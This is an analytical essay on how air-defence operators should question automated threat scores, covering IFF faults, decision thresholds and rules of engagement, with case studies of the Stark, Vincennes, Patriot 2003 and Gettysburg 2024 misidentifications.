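The same faults leave Track B's score at 0.89, because it is based on the track's closing course and a match with a missile seeker's radar, not on IFF or the data link. An operator who discounts every high score on hearing that the interrogator is down would be wrong about Track B. For this track, the operator needs to check whether the radar signal came from that aircraft. If it came from another aircraft on the same bearing, the match's factor of 24 becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.25. With the interrogator down, however, the crew can no longer get a friendly reply that would lower Track B's score.

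The operator should correct the source rather than the individual score. Marking the interrogator as down lets the software recalculate every track that depends on it, whereas lowering the score for Track A alone leaves every other silent airliner or friendly jet with a score that is too high.

### Finding the best innocent explanation

In the next two steps, the operator interprets the evidence. The main evidence against classifying Track A as a threat is its position in a friendly recovery corridor. The missing evidence includes a radio call, the civil flight plans and word from the carrier on which aircraft it expects back.

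Cohen and colleagues taught officers to find alternative explanations using the crystal ball technique. The officer imagines that an infallible source has declared the current conclusion wrong, although every observation is correct, and must explain how. The source then rejects that explanation and asks for another. For Track A, the officer might suggest an electrical fault, then a pilot who forgot to switch the transponder back on, then a fault in the ship's own interrogator. Each explanation has consequences the crew can check. For example, a pilot who forgot the transponder will probably answer the radio, while a pilot with an electrical fault may not.

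One of the incidents resembles Track A. An aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, low and slow, with no radar emissions and no reply to IFF. The anti-air warfare officer knew that friendly pilots sometimes turned off their transponders near hostile territory and forgot to turn them on again. He still tried to explain how an attacker could be flying so slowly:

- It might be searching for the ship by eye, but it was flying straight.
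- It might already know the ship's position, but it was not heading directly for it.
- It might be searching by radar, but the ship had detected no emissions.
- It might be planning to fire blind, which he couldn't rule out but thought implausible.

The officer delayed the engagement and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The aircraft immediately switched on its transponder, which identified it as friendly.

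The danger of this technique is that a person can explain away anything. Liebhaber and Feher found that officers explained away about a third of conflicting readings. Cohen and colleagues advise officers to count the assumptions each explanation needs and judge how plausible they are. In a Gulf of Sidra incident, an aircraft appeared at close range, ignored a radio warning and began to circle. The tactical action officer thought it was an attacker with a broken radar. The captain thought it was a friend with a broken radio, flying a poor version of the triangle that signals a returning aircraft. Both explanations needed broken equipment, but an attacker was unlikely to circle in plain view. The captain treated the aircraft as probably friendly, kept weapons ready in case he was wrong, and turned out to be right.

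These cases come from interviews about a few memorable incidents, so they show how experienced officers reason but not how often they are right. Cohen and colleagues also ran two training trials. At the Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 others attended unrelated sessions. At the Naval Postgraduate School, 35 officers had two longer training sessions, and there was no control group.

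| Measure | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence found at each pause | 1.4 trained, 0.9 untrained | 1.6 before, 2.6 after |
| Alternative assessments suggested at each pause | 3.6 trained, 3.3 untrained (not significant) | 2.7 before, 3.8 after |
| Agreement with an expert, in one of two test scenarios | 77 per cent trained, 43 per cent untrained | 60 per cent before, 81 per cent after |

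In the other test scenario at each school, training did not change agreement with the expert. The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios, so agreement with him is not quite the same as accuracy. Practice may also explain some of the gains at the school without a control group. A more serious limit on applying the results to a threat display is that the simulation stopped while officers answered questions, including direct questions about conflicting evidence. The trials are good evidence that officers can learn to find conflicting evidence, but they don't establish that officers will look for it while an aircraft is closing and the screen shows a score of 0.89.

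Such training did not reduce officers' confidence in either trial, though it is reasonable to worry that it makes them hesitate. In a test with Army officers, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues also found no loss of confidence (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*).

### Choosing an independent observation

NATO's airspace-control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, describes three ways to identify an aircraft. In cooperative identification, the aircraft answers an interrogation or reports its own identity over a secure link. Non-cooperative identification uses sensors to recognise a characteristic feature, such as an image or a radar emission. Procedural identification relies on whether the aircraft follows the agreed heights, speeds and routes.

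These categories help an operator choose a check that is independent of the evidence already in the score. Track A's two missing signals are both failures of cooperative identification, and one electrical fault could cause both. A non-cooperative check, such as visual identification by a friendly fighter pilot, does not depend on the tracked aircraft's electronics.

Another IFF interrogation is much quicker, but a second silence would add little evidence. Suppose that out of 100 friendly aircraft, 8 have a dead transponder and 2 miss a reply by chance. Nearly all of the 2 would answer a second interrogation, leaving about 8 silent. The combined ratio for two silences is therefore about 12.5, not the 100 obtained by multiplying 10 by 10, and Track A's score would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91. A valid reply would replace the earlier silence as evidence. If friends are 50 times more likely than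 enemies to give one, the score would drop below 0.02. The interrogation is worth sending for the chance of a reply, but the crew should not treat a second silence as confirmation.

Mode 5, NATO's current military IFF, includes a "lethal interrogation" intended as a last safeguard against friendly fire during an engagement. *AJP-3.3.5* prohibits crews from using it to decide an aircraft's identity, so the button on Track A's panel should send an ordinary interrogation.

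Doctrine supplies several other checks. When a friendly aircraft reports to a controller, ALSSA accepts the following as ways to establish its identity:

- a valid IFF reply
- the aircraft's own position report on Link 16
- secure voice contact that matches the radar track
- a correct answer to an authentication challenge
- compliance with the airspace orders or the briefed safe routes

Track A appears to satisfy the last of these, though the special instructions for each operation set the exact procedures. A controller can also send a fighter to investigate. An F-15's cockpit shows this order as "Visual ID".

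A crew can use a "declare" call to ask another unit to identify a contact, giving the contact's position and height. The permitted answers include "friendly", "neutral", "hostile" and "unable". "Unable" is valuable because the crew could mistake a guess for independent evidence. The operator should also ask what the other unit's own sensors have detected. If the other crew is only reading the shared identity from Link 16, its answer repeats the first ship's judgement.

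Radio queries, warnings and some of the ship's own actions can make a contact reveal its intent. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) describe pilot sessions in which ten teams handled ambiguous contacts in a simulated combat information center. The teams were supposed to do everything possible to determine intent before engaging, and decoys and flares were among their options. Few teams used fire-control radar to provoke a response, and only one turned the ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn with it.

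Each of these actions takes time to work. At 30 knots, a ship moves about 3.7 km in four minutes, far enough to show whether Track A is following it or keeping to the corridor. In 30 seconds the ship moves less than 500 m, and Track A may not need to turn to follow it. A radio query is faster, but a lack of reply is weak evidence. The pilot may be on another frequency, or the fault that disabled the transponder may also have disabled the radio.

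### Changing the identity and telling the team

Anyone on the team can question a score, but doctrine limits who can change an identity. In a US joint operation, according to ALSSA, the area air defence commander sets the identification policy with the joint force commander's approval and normally delegates its execution to the tactical level. A carrier strike group operating alone performs this role through its own warfare commanders. *AJP-3.3.5* requires the identification authority to use approved criteria, and states that both the authority and the criteria may have to change with the situation. US Air Force doctrine separately lists the authorities to identify, to commit forces and to engage, so permission to change "suspect" to "unknown" does not give an operator any authority over weapons.

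A change in score doesn't always justify changing a track's identity. With the invented losses used earlier to choose between labels, "suspect" remains the best label for Track A when the interrogator is down and the score is 0.44. Its expected loss is 7.8, compared with 11.7 for "unknown" and 56 for "hostile". If the data link is also down and the score is 0.21, "unknown" has a slightly lower expected loss than "suspect", 8.2 compared with 8.9. The operator should report the fault in both cases, because the commander may be about to act on the old score.

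The final step often fails in practice. Hutchins and Kowalski counted 148 errors across the ten teams, including 33 cases of a lost tactical picture, 21 messages within the team that nobody acted on and 11 failures to inform higher authority. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant one already declared hostile, even when ordering action against the hostile aircraft. Teams also failed to stop warnings to an aircraft they had identified as harmless.

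A useful report gives the track number with a bearing or position, the new identity, the reason, and any action that should stop. For example, the operator might report that Track A, bearing 040, is now unknown because IFF and the data link are down, and ask the team to hold any engagement until a fighter has looked at it. The tactical action officer should repeat the track number and identity so the operator can catch a swapped number at once.

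### The probability at which acting costs less

Decision theory gives a simple threshold for acting on a score. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile. L_false is the loss from acting against a track that is not hostile, and L_miss is the loss from failing to act against one that is. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × L_false

expected loss from holding back = p × L_miss

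Acting has the lower expected loss when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_false. Adding p × L_false to both sides gives p × (L_false + L_miss) > L_false, and therefore:

p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss from a miss is three times the loss from shooting down a friend, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. Track A's original score of 0.89 is above both thresholds. With the interrogator down, the score falls to 0.44, which is below 0.5 but above 0.25, so the fault reverses the decision only if the losses are equal. With the data link down as well, the score falls to 0.21, below both thresholds. If the loss from shooting down a friend were ten times the loss from a miss, the threshold would be 0.91, and even the original score would not justify firing.

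Each action has its own threshold. A needless radio warning does very little harm. If failing to warn an attacker does 20 times as much harm, the crew should send the warning at any score above about 0.05.

The formula also leaves out the option of checking first, which is often the best choice. Suppose both losses are 100 and the score is 0.44. Holding back has an expected loss of 44 and acting has one of 56. A check that settled the identity for certain would be worth waiting for if the delay added less than 44 to the expected loss. A less certain check would justify a smaller added loss. Cohen and colleagues teach much the same comparison in words. They say an officer should keep thinking only if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual or doubtful.

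### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set a different test from this formula. The US standing rules, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Both conditions concern what the other side does. Track A's score of 0.89 rests largely on what the aircraft has failed to transmit, and a high probability based on missing transmissions is not the same as demonstrated intent.

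The rules also serve purposes that a loss figure for a single track can't measure. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US military legal reference, explains that the rules combine national policy, mission requirements and law. They may forbid attacks on certain targets, or the use of certain weapons, to influence world opinion or limit escalation. A commander can't set aside such a limit just because a calculation favours firing.

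Meeting the rules of engagement doesn't settle whether to fire either. In one incident that Cohen and colleagues analysed, two Iranian fighters circled within weapons range of a US cruiser and repeatedly locked their fire-control radars on it. The captain noted that this already satisfied the rules, but he concluded that the pilots meant to harass the ship, and he brought its defences to a high state of readiness. In a training scenario, most officers held fire as a group of Iranian fighters approached. After an Iranian boat had fired on them, most engaged a similar group, although the rules applied in the same way both times. The boat's attack had changed their estimate of Iranian intent, and the rules left room for that judgement.

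Cohen and colleagues object to the use of probabilities here, because a commander cannot visualise or plan for an aircraft that is "70 per cent hostile". The aircraft is either attacking or it isn't, and the crew needs a plan for each case. This is a good reason not to show the number alone. The arithmetic is still useful for weighing evidence, because few people would guess that a 10 per cent chance of a faulty interrogator nearly halves the weight of a missing reply.

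### Raising a low score

An operator also needs to be able to challenge a score that is too low. Suppose an aircraft has a threat score of 0.10, partly because it appears to have sent a civil transponder reply, which the software treats as ten times more likely from a harmless aircraft than from a threat. The operator notices that another aircraft on nearly the same bearing could have sent the reply. Without the reply as evidence, the odds that the aircraft is a threat rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and the score becomes 0.53.

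The same six steps apply, except that in the fourth the operator asks how a hostile aircraft could have produced such harmless-looking evidence. It could easily have produced a civil reply, because civil codes are unencrypted and any aircraft can transmit one, but a valid encrypted military reply would be much harder to produce.

Crews will rarely open low-scoring tracks without a prompt. A sensible design would let any operator mark one for attention without first changing its identity. Marking a track takes the team a few seconds, but declaring it "hostile" could lead to an engagement, so that declaration should need the same authority whether the software or a person proposes it. The display could also flag low scores that depend on a single item of evidence, since an error in that item can hide a threat.

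### Keeping an override in force

Suppose the carrier reports by voice that a damaged jet is returning without radios. The officer with identification authority changes Track A to "assumed friend", but the software has no record of the call and still gives the track a score of 0.89. Public doctrine covers how units settle a disagreement about identity, but most of what the software should do afterwards has to be inferred from the errors described above.

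When an operator changes a track's identity, the system should record who made the change, when, the old and new identities, the score at the time and the reason. Operators don't have time to type an explanation during an engagement, so they could choose a reason from a short list, such as "source faulty", "evidence belongs to another track" or "outside information", and add the details by voice.

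The reason is useful during the watch as well as in a later investigation, because it determines when the override should be reviewed. If the carrier reports that its damaged jet has landed while Track A is still inbound, the reason no longer holds. The operator could attach the jet's expected landing time to the override, and the software could prompt for a review then. If the override was based on a broken interrogator, the software should prompt for a review when the interrogator is working again. If Track A is still silent at that point, the factor of 10 applies again.

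Until the review, the panel should show the disagreement, for example as "Assumed friend, set by operator at 14:32; software estimate 0.89". If the panel hid the estimate, a relieving watchstander would not know about the disagreement. Repeating the alarm every few seconds would be worse, because the crew has already answered it. A new alert should appear only when new evidence arrives or the reason expires, and it should show which.

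The software must not silently restore the old identity. An automatic identification rule could restore it by running again on the same data, or another ship could send it back over the data link. The radar could also lose the aircraft and give it a new track number, which would separate it from the override. In each case, the system should keep the identity the operator assigned and ask for confirmation. After a lost track, it should also warn that the new track may be a different aircraft.

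Other ships need to know quickly when a track's identity is changed, because they may be aiming at the same aircraft. When units disagree about the identity of a Link 16 track, ALSSA's manual requires them to settle it by voice on a dedicated radio channel. In the manual's example, one unit gives the track number, identity and aircraft type, and the other repeats them. Software can help by alerting every ship that shares the track, sending the reason with the new identity, and listing the ships that have not acknowledged. A ship with its own evidence can then challenge the change instead of copying it.

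### With 30 seconds left

The operator should first check that the figure is right. Cohen and colleagues found that less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as a contact came within the published range of its weapons. Experienced officers considered the ranges at which that opponent had actually fired before, the visibility, and anything the aircraft would have to do before launching. They also gained time by deciding in advance what would trigger a response. In the controlled trial, 13 per cent of trained officers made such plans at each pause, compared with 6 per cent of the control group.

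If only 30 seconds really do remain, the operator should keep these parts of the procedure, with rough times for each:

1. Read the main evidence, the main counter-evidence and any fault warning (5 seconds).
2. Send one more IFF interrogation and look for a reply (5 seconds).
3. Tell the tactical action officer the track number, the identity and the main doubt, and hear the number repeated (10 seconds).

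That leaves 10 seconds for the decision and the order. The operator should skip the full evidence list, the search for further innocent explanations, the visual check and turning the ship. A radio warning can continue if someone else is already sending it, but the operator should not wait for an answer. The system can record the override immediately and prompt the operator for the reason later.

Even this shortened version should include the source check, because it takes a glance and can halve Track A's score. If the operator can't tell whether the interrogator works, the report should include the words "IFF unverified". The limits on who may change an identity or order an engagement still apply, as does the obligation of self-defence. An unfinished check is no reason to hold fire against an aircraft that has begun an attack.

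## Four cases of mistaken identification, 1987 to 2024

US forces misjudged aircraft in four well-documented cases between 1987 and 2024. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an attacking jet, and a year later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly jets. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier group.

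None of these cases tested an explainable machine-learning classifier. The crews of Stark and Vincennes identified aircraft themselves from sensor readings, Patriot classified objects by fixed rules, and the public accounts of the Gettysburg accident mention no learned model. The cases are useful because investigators established much of what the sensors detected and what the crews believed. But they are all failures, and nobody investigates when a crew under the same pressure identifies an aircraft correctly, so we can't use them to estimate how often a better display would help.

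### USS Stark and a threat rated too low

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran and was attacking ships that carried Iranian oil. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which covers the Vincennes case, calls the attack on Stark erroneous.

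Stark's crew had enough evidence to be suspicious. An American radar aircraft had reported the jet, Stark's own radar tracked it, and the ship's ESM receiver detected the jet's radar. But Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack tankers and had left American warships alone, so the crew expected this one to pass. They reacted too late when it turned towards the ship, radioed it only in the last minutes and never fired a weapon. A lookout saw the first missile seconds before it hit. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, held the captain and the tactical action officer mainly responsible.

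The turn appeared on the radar display and the radar signal on the ESM operator's console, so a person had to connect the two. A display that combined them could have prompted an earlier warning, even if it had used the crew's low estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose one such jet in 1,000 attacks a warship, and the turn and the radar signal are independent and each 20 times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless jet. The odds of an attack are then 400 to 999, a probability of 29 per cent. That is too low to justify firing if shooting down a harmless jet and failing to fire on an attacker are equally bad, but far above the 5 per cent at which a radio warning was worth sending in the earlier example.

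After the attack on Stark, the US government revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The officers who investigated the Vincennes shootdown listed the memory of that attack among the reasons the captain decided to fire.

### Recorded data and crew reports on USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and heading towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from Vincennes destroyed it, killing some 290 people.

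The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its track data, which investigators could compare with what the crew reported or later recalled. The table gives four examples of recalled altitude.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
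| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

In the last 72 seconds of its flight, the airliner climbed from 11,400 to 13,500 feet, a rate of 1,750 feet a minute, and it never descended before the missiles hit it. Yet the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer at one of the air-defence consoles, kept announcing that it was descending. Another officer gave the rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which at the aircraft's recorded speed would have been a dive of about 6,400 feet a minute.

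The display made this mistake easier. Each operator's console gave altitude as a number in a text readout, and the large screens in front of the captain couldn't show current altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare it with the new one. The investigators thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Some recollections may also have formed after the event. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

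#### One stray IFF reply

The combat system recorded only one IFF code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. But the identification supervisor saw a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters.

The reply probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the aircraft, but his IFF equipment stayed set to receive replies from the distance of the airport until someone adjusted it by hand. Radio signals also travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply.

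The coordinator then interrogated the aircraft again, as a careful operator should, and got only the civil reply. By then the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 to the whole team, and another operator had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, with no indication that the label rested on one reply that nobody had managed to repeat.

#### Innocent signs that counted as hostile

The captain also took several observations as signs of attack, though they were weak evidence. One was that the airliner was about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre of its air route, because he had seen airliners stay close to the centre. The route was 20 nautical miles wide, so the aircraft was well inside it, but the large screen showed the route as a single line, drawn slightly out of place.

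The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the narrow beam of an airliner's weather radar would probably have missed the ship while the aircraft was climbing. Silence was therefore expected from either type of aircraft, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The pilots also did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The investigators found that the pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency, and that the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were meant for.

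Some crew members on two ships judged the aircraft more accurately. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, operators saw a climbing aircraft with a civil code, and some decided it was an airliner. The frigate's tactical action officer didn't recall hearing them. On Vincennes, an officer told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

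Standing orders also required ships to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the airliner started with a hostile label before there was any sensor evidence. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered a correction to this guidance after the shootdown.

#### Whether the right altitude would have changed the decision

Senior officers disagreed about how much the reports of a descent influenced the captain's decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if the combat system's data had been his only source. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude alone was unlikely to have determined the decision, because the aircraft was approaching from a military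 airfield during a battle and wasn't answering.

The disagreement depends on how strong the other evidence was, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a rapid descent towards the ship is 10 times as likely from an attacker as from other aircraft, and a steady climb only 0.3 times as likely. If the captain at first thought the odds of an attack were even, the false report of a descent would raise the probability to 91 per cent, while a true report of a climb would lower it to 23 per cent. But if the other evidence had already put the odds at 9 to 1 in his mind, the true report would lower the probability only to 73 per cent. Crowe in effect assumed that the other evidence was strong. Much of it was weak, as the air route and the missing radar signals show, so Crist's view seems more convincing.

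Even Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The later TADMUS programme developed displays that went further and plotted a track's past movement.

Operators can miss accurate information on a display when other things demand their attention. The captain first heard of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he kept his own screen on the gunboats. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer who accepted the spoken reports without looking at the console directly in front of him, which showed the correct altitude.

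### Patriot batteries and two friendly jets

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies an object by comparing the object's flight path and speed with stored criteria. It can then recommend firing or fire automatically. This process led to two fatal errors in March and April 2003.

The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft by IFF and received no valid reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard.

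A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, concluded that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the jet. The battery was also still waiting for its own communications equipment, and the lack of it limited the battery's contact with headquarters and its view of the wider air traffic.

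The missing IFF reply therefore looked like a second piece of evidence for a missile but added little. The crew needed an independent check, such as a report from headquarters about returning aircraft. Waiting might also have helped, since the board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

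On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF), the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

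The last criticism is partly about base rates. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would still have produced about four false missile alarms.

A panel of supporting evidence could have shown the crew that shot down the Tornado which criteria its flight path had met and that headquarters had not confirmed the threat. But it might also have made matters worse, because even an accurate list of a matching flight path, a matching speed and a missing IFF reply would have given the crew three apparent reasons to believe a classification based on unsuitable criteria.

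### USS Gettysburg and the returning Super Hornets

Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed a jet configured to refuel other aircraft, after both aviators had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

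The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. Air Force Times took the following sequence from the 152-page document.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier group launches strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships |
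| Before 23:25 | Jets return to the carrier, and two that the cruiser will soon target carry the label "unknown" |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles and also targets a third jet without firing at it |
| The next five minutes, nearly | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The crew had reason to expect missiles. Fortune (2024) reported Central Command's statement that ships and aircraft had already shot down several Houthi drones and an anti-ship cruise missile. Watchstanders also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. That belief may have contributed more to the misidentification than any sensor reading, because it left almost no innocent explanation for a silent object near the ships.

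#### What the sensors could and could not tell the crew

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old replies, left out military Mode 5 replies, or failed to connect replies with tracks from the network that combines the group's radar data. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks.

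The watchstanders did not know that IFF wasn't working. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working properly. The crew therefore saw no reason to discount a missing IFF reply.

The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The carrier group's airborne radar aircraft was overhead, but its radar had problems. So just when the crew needed a source that didn't depend on IFF or Link 16, they had fewer than usual.

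Some evidence still pointed to friendly aircraft. The first jet was on its approach to the carrier, where the crew should have expected friendly aircraft. Jets also slow down to land, and in the final stage of a carrier landing, a Super Hornet flies at roughly 70 m/s, about a quarter of the speed of a subsonic cruise missile. The public accounts don't include the speed and height shown on the cruiser's screens, or how far the jets had slowed, so we can't tell how clear this evidence was.

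The investigators judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the commanding officer. They did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse, because they thought he could have understood the faults and allowed for them. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) also reports that they faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

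Over-reliance on technology complicates the case for an evidence panel, because the panel is itself more technology. A panel that listed "no IFF reply" without showing whether the interrogator was working would have strengthened the crew's false belief. One that displayed "IFF unreliable, no confirmed friendly reply in the past hour" might have weakened it. The software could show such a warning only if it detected the fault, which is hard when old replies remain on the screen and look current. One way to detect the fault would be to regularly interrogate an aircraft whose identity the crew already knew.

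Gettysburg's crew could not have repaired the underlying problem themselves. A Navy official told TWZ that faults in how the combat system worked with IFF affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

#### Training, communication and command

Other causes did not involve the displays. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The ship had returned to the group three days earlier, and its crew took no part in planning the strikes. An official in the strike group told investigators that the group's joint training at sea had been too short to find out what didn't work and try something else.

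This separation affected what the crew knew that night. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air-defence commander had not fully approved it and it did not reach every unit. The cruiser's captain was surprised when commanders reassigned the strike jets, and he called his superiors to object. A better plan for the jets' return would have given his team reason to question the belief that all the jets had landed.

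Communication then failed during the engagement. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, some messages went unacknowledged, and the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members speak up firmly when they think a senior officer is making a mistake. The investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command about a month later. In his endorsement of the report, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part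 of the blame because he had not properly assessed the combined risk from faulty equipment and an ill-prepared group.

The evidence neither establishes fatigue as a cause nor rules it out. The accounts describe great stress and a high pace of operations, but none includes a finding on how tired the cruiser's crew was, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

The crew's standard of proof is also uncertain. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the accident, conjectures that a group under attack must shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly", with Mode 5 IFF as the last check. If so, a faulty interrogator could make every returning jet a target, and only evidence that positively identified a jet as friendly would protect it.

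### Whether a better panel would have prevented each error

The table sets out what a panel might have added in each case. The third column assumes that the software had the necessary data.

| Case | Evidence that could have changed the decision | What a panel could have shown | What it could not have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | The jet's turn towards the ship and its radar signal | A threat score that rose as the jet turned | The assumption that Iraqi jets were harmless, and weapons that weren't ready |
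| Vincennes | A steady climb and a civil IFF code | "Climbing", and one military reply that nobody could repeat | The captain's focus on the gunboats, and an order to assume that aircraft from Iran were enemies |
| Patriot (Tornado) | The jet's later flight path and news of returning aircraft | The criteria the track met, and "headquarters not consulted" | Missing communications equipment, and a fault aboard the Tornado |
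| Gettysburg | The jets' approach to the carrier and the state of IFF | "IFF unreliable", and friendly jets still in the air | Too little joint training, an incomplete plan, and calls that the crew didn't hear |

Vincennes is the strongest case for the panel, because the combat system held the correct altitude and IFF code throughout. The crew misread this evidence, and showing its direction and source would directly address that error. Stark's crew also had the evidence, but an alert could only have shortened the time they took to act on it. They would still have had to send a warning or prepare their weapons.

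The Patriot and Gettysburg crews treated the lack of an identification reply as evidence of a threat. A panel can correct that mistake if it shows how often friendly aircraft would fail to reply under present conditions. But the Patriot crew could not see the fault aboard the Tornado, and Gettysburg's watchstanders did not know about the faults in their own equipment. Software that lacked the same information would have calculated and displayed the wrong likelihood ratio.

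Some evidence never reached the person who had to decide. Operators on Sides had identified the airliner, but their conclusion did not reach the captain of Vincennes. Gettysburg did not receive the full plans for the returning jets. A panel can list a check that nobody has made, such as asking another ship or the carrier, but a person still has to contact them and get an answer.

Hindsight also makes the panel look more decisive than it would have been. We now know that the climb and the civil code mattered, but the captain of Vincennes would have seen them beside an approach from a military airfield, an unanswered warning and a possible F-14. A better panel could plausibly have prevented the Vincennes error, and the Gettysburg error if fault detection had worked. The case that it would have prevented the Stark and Patriot errors is weak.

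## Whether shown evidence helps people catch wrong advice

An evidence panel protects a crew from a wrong threat score only if operators reject more wrong scores when they can see the evidence. The share of wrong scores that operators reject is the catch rate. A panel may instead reduce the wrongful rejection rate, the share of correct scores that operators reject. If people who reject wrong advice then find the right answer, overall accuracy is:

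accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − w) + e × c

Suppose 10 per cent of scores are wrong, and operators reject half of the wrong scores and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Their accuracy is 77 per cent. If a panel showing the supporting evidence cuts rejections of correct scores to 10 per cent, but also cuts rejections of wrong scores from 50 to 30 per cent, accuracy rises to 84 per cent. The crew makes fewer mistakes in total but accepts more of the wrong scores, and one of those could lead it to fire on an airliner.

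Trust and workload, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, can move in yet other directions.

### Pilots and defence staff identifying targets

In an experiment published by Helldin in 2014, fighter pilots classified objects most accurately when an automated aid showed the reasoning behind its suggestion. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes the three displays, which offered no automated advice, a suggested class, or a suggested class with the aid's reasoning. When they saw the reasoning, pilots also took longer to decide and had a higher workload. The display with reasoning held much more information than the others, so the extra data may have helped the pilots as much as the explanation did.

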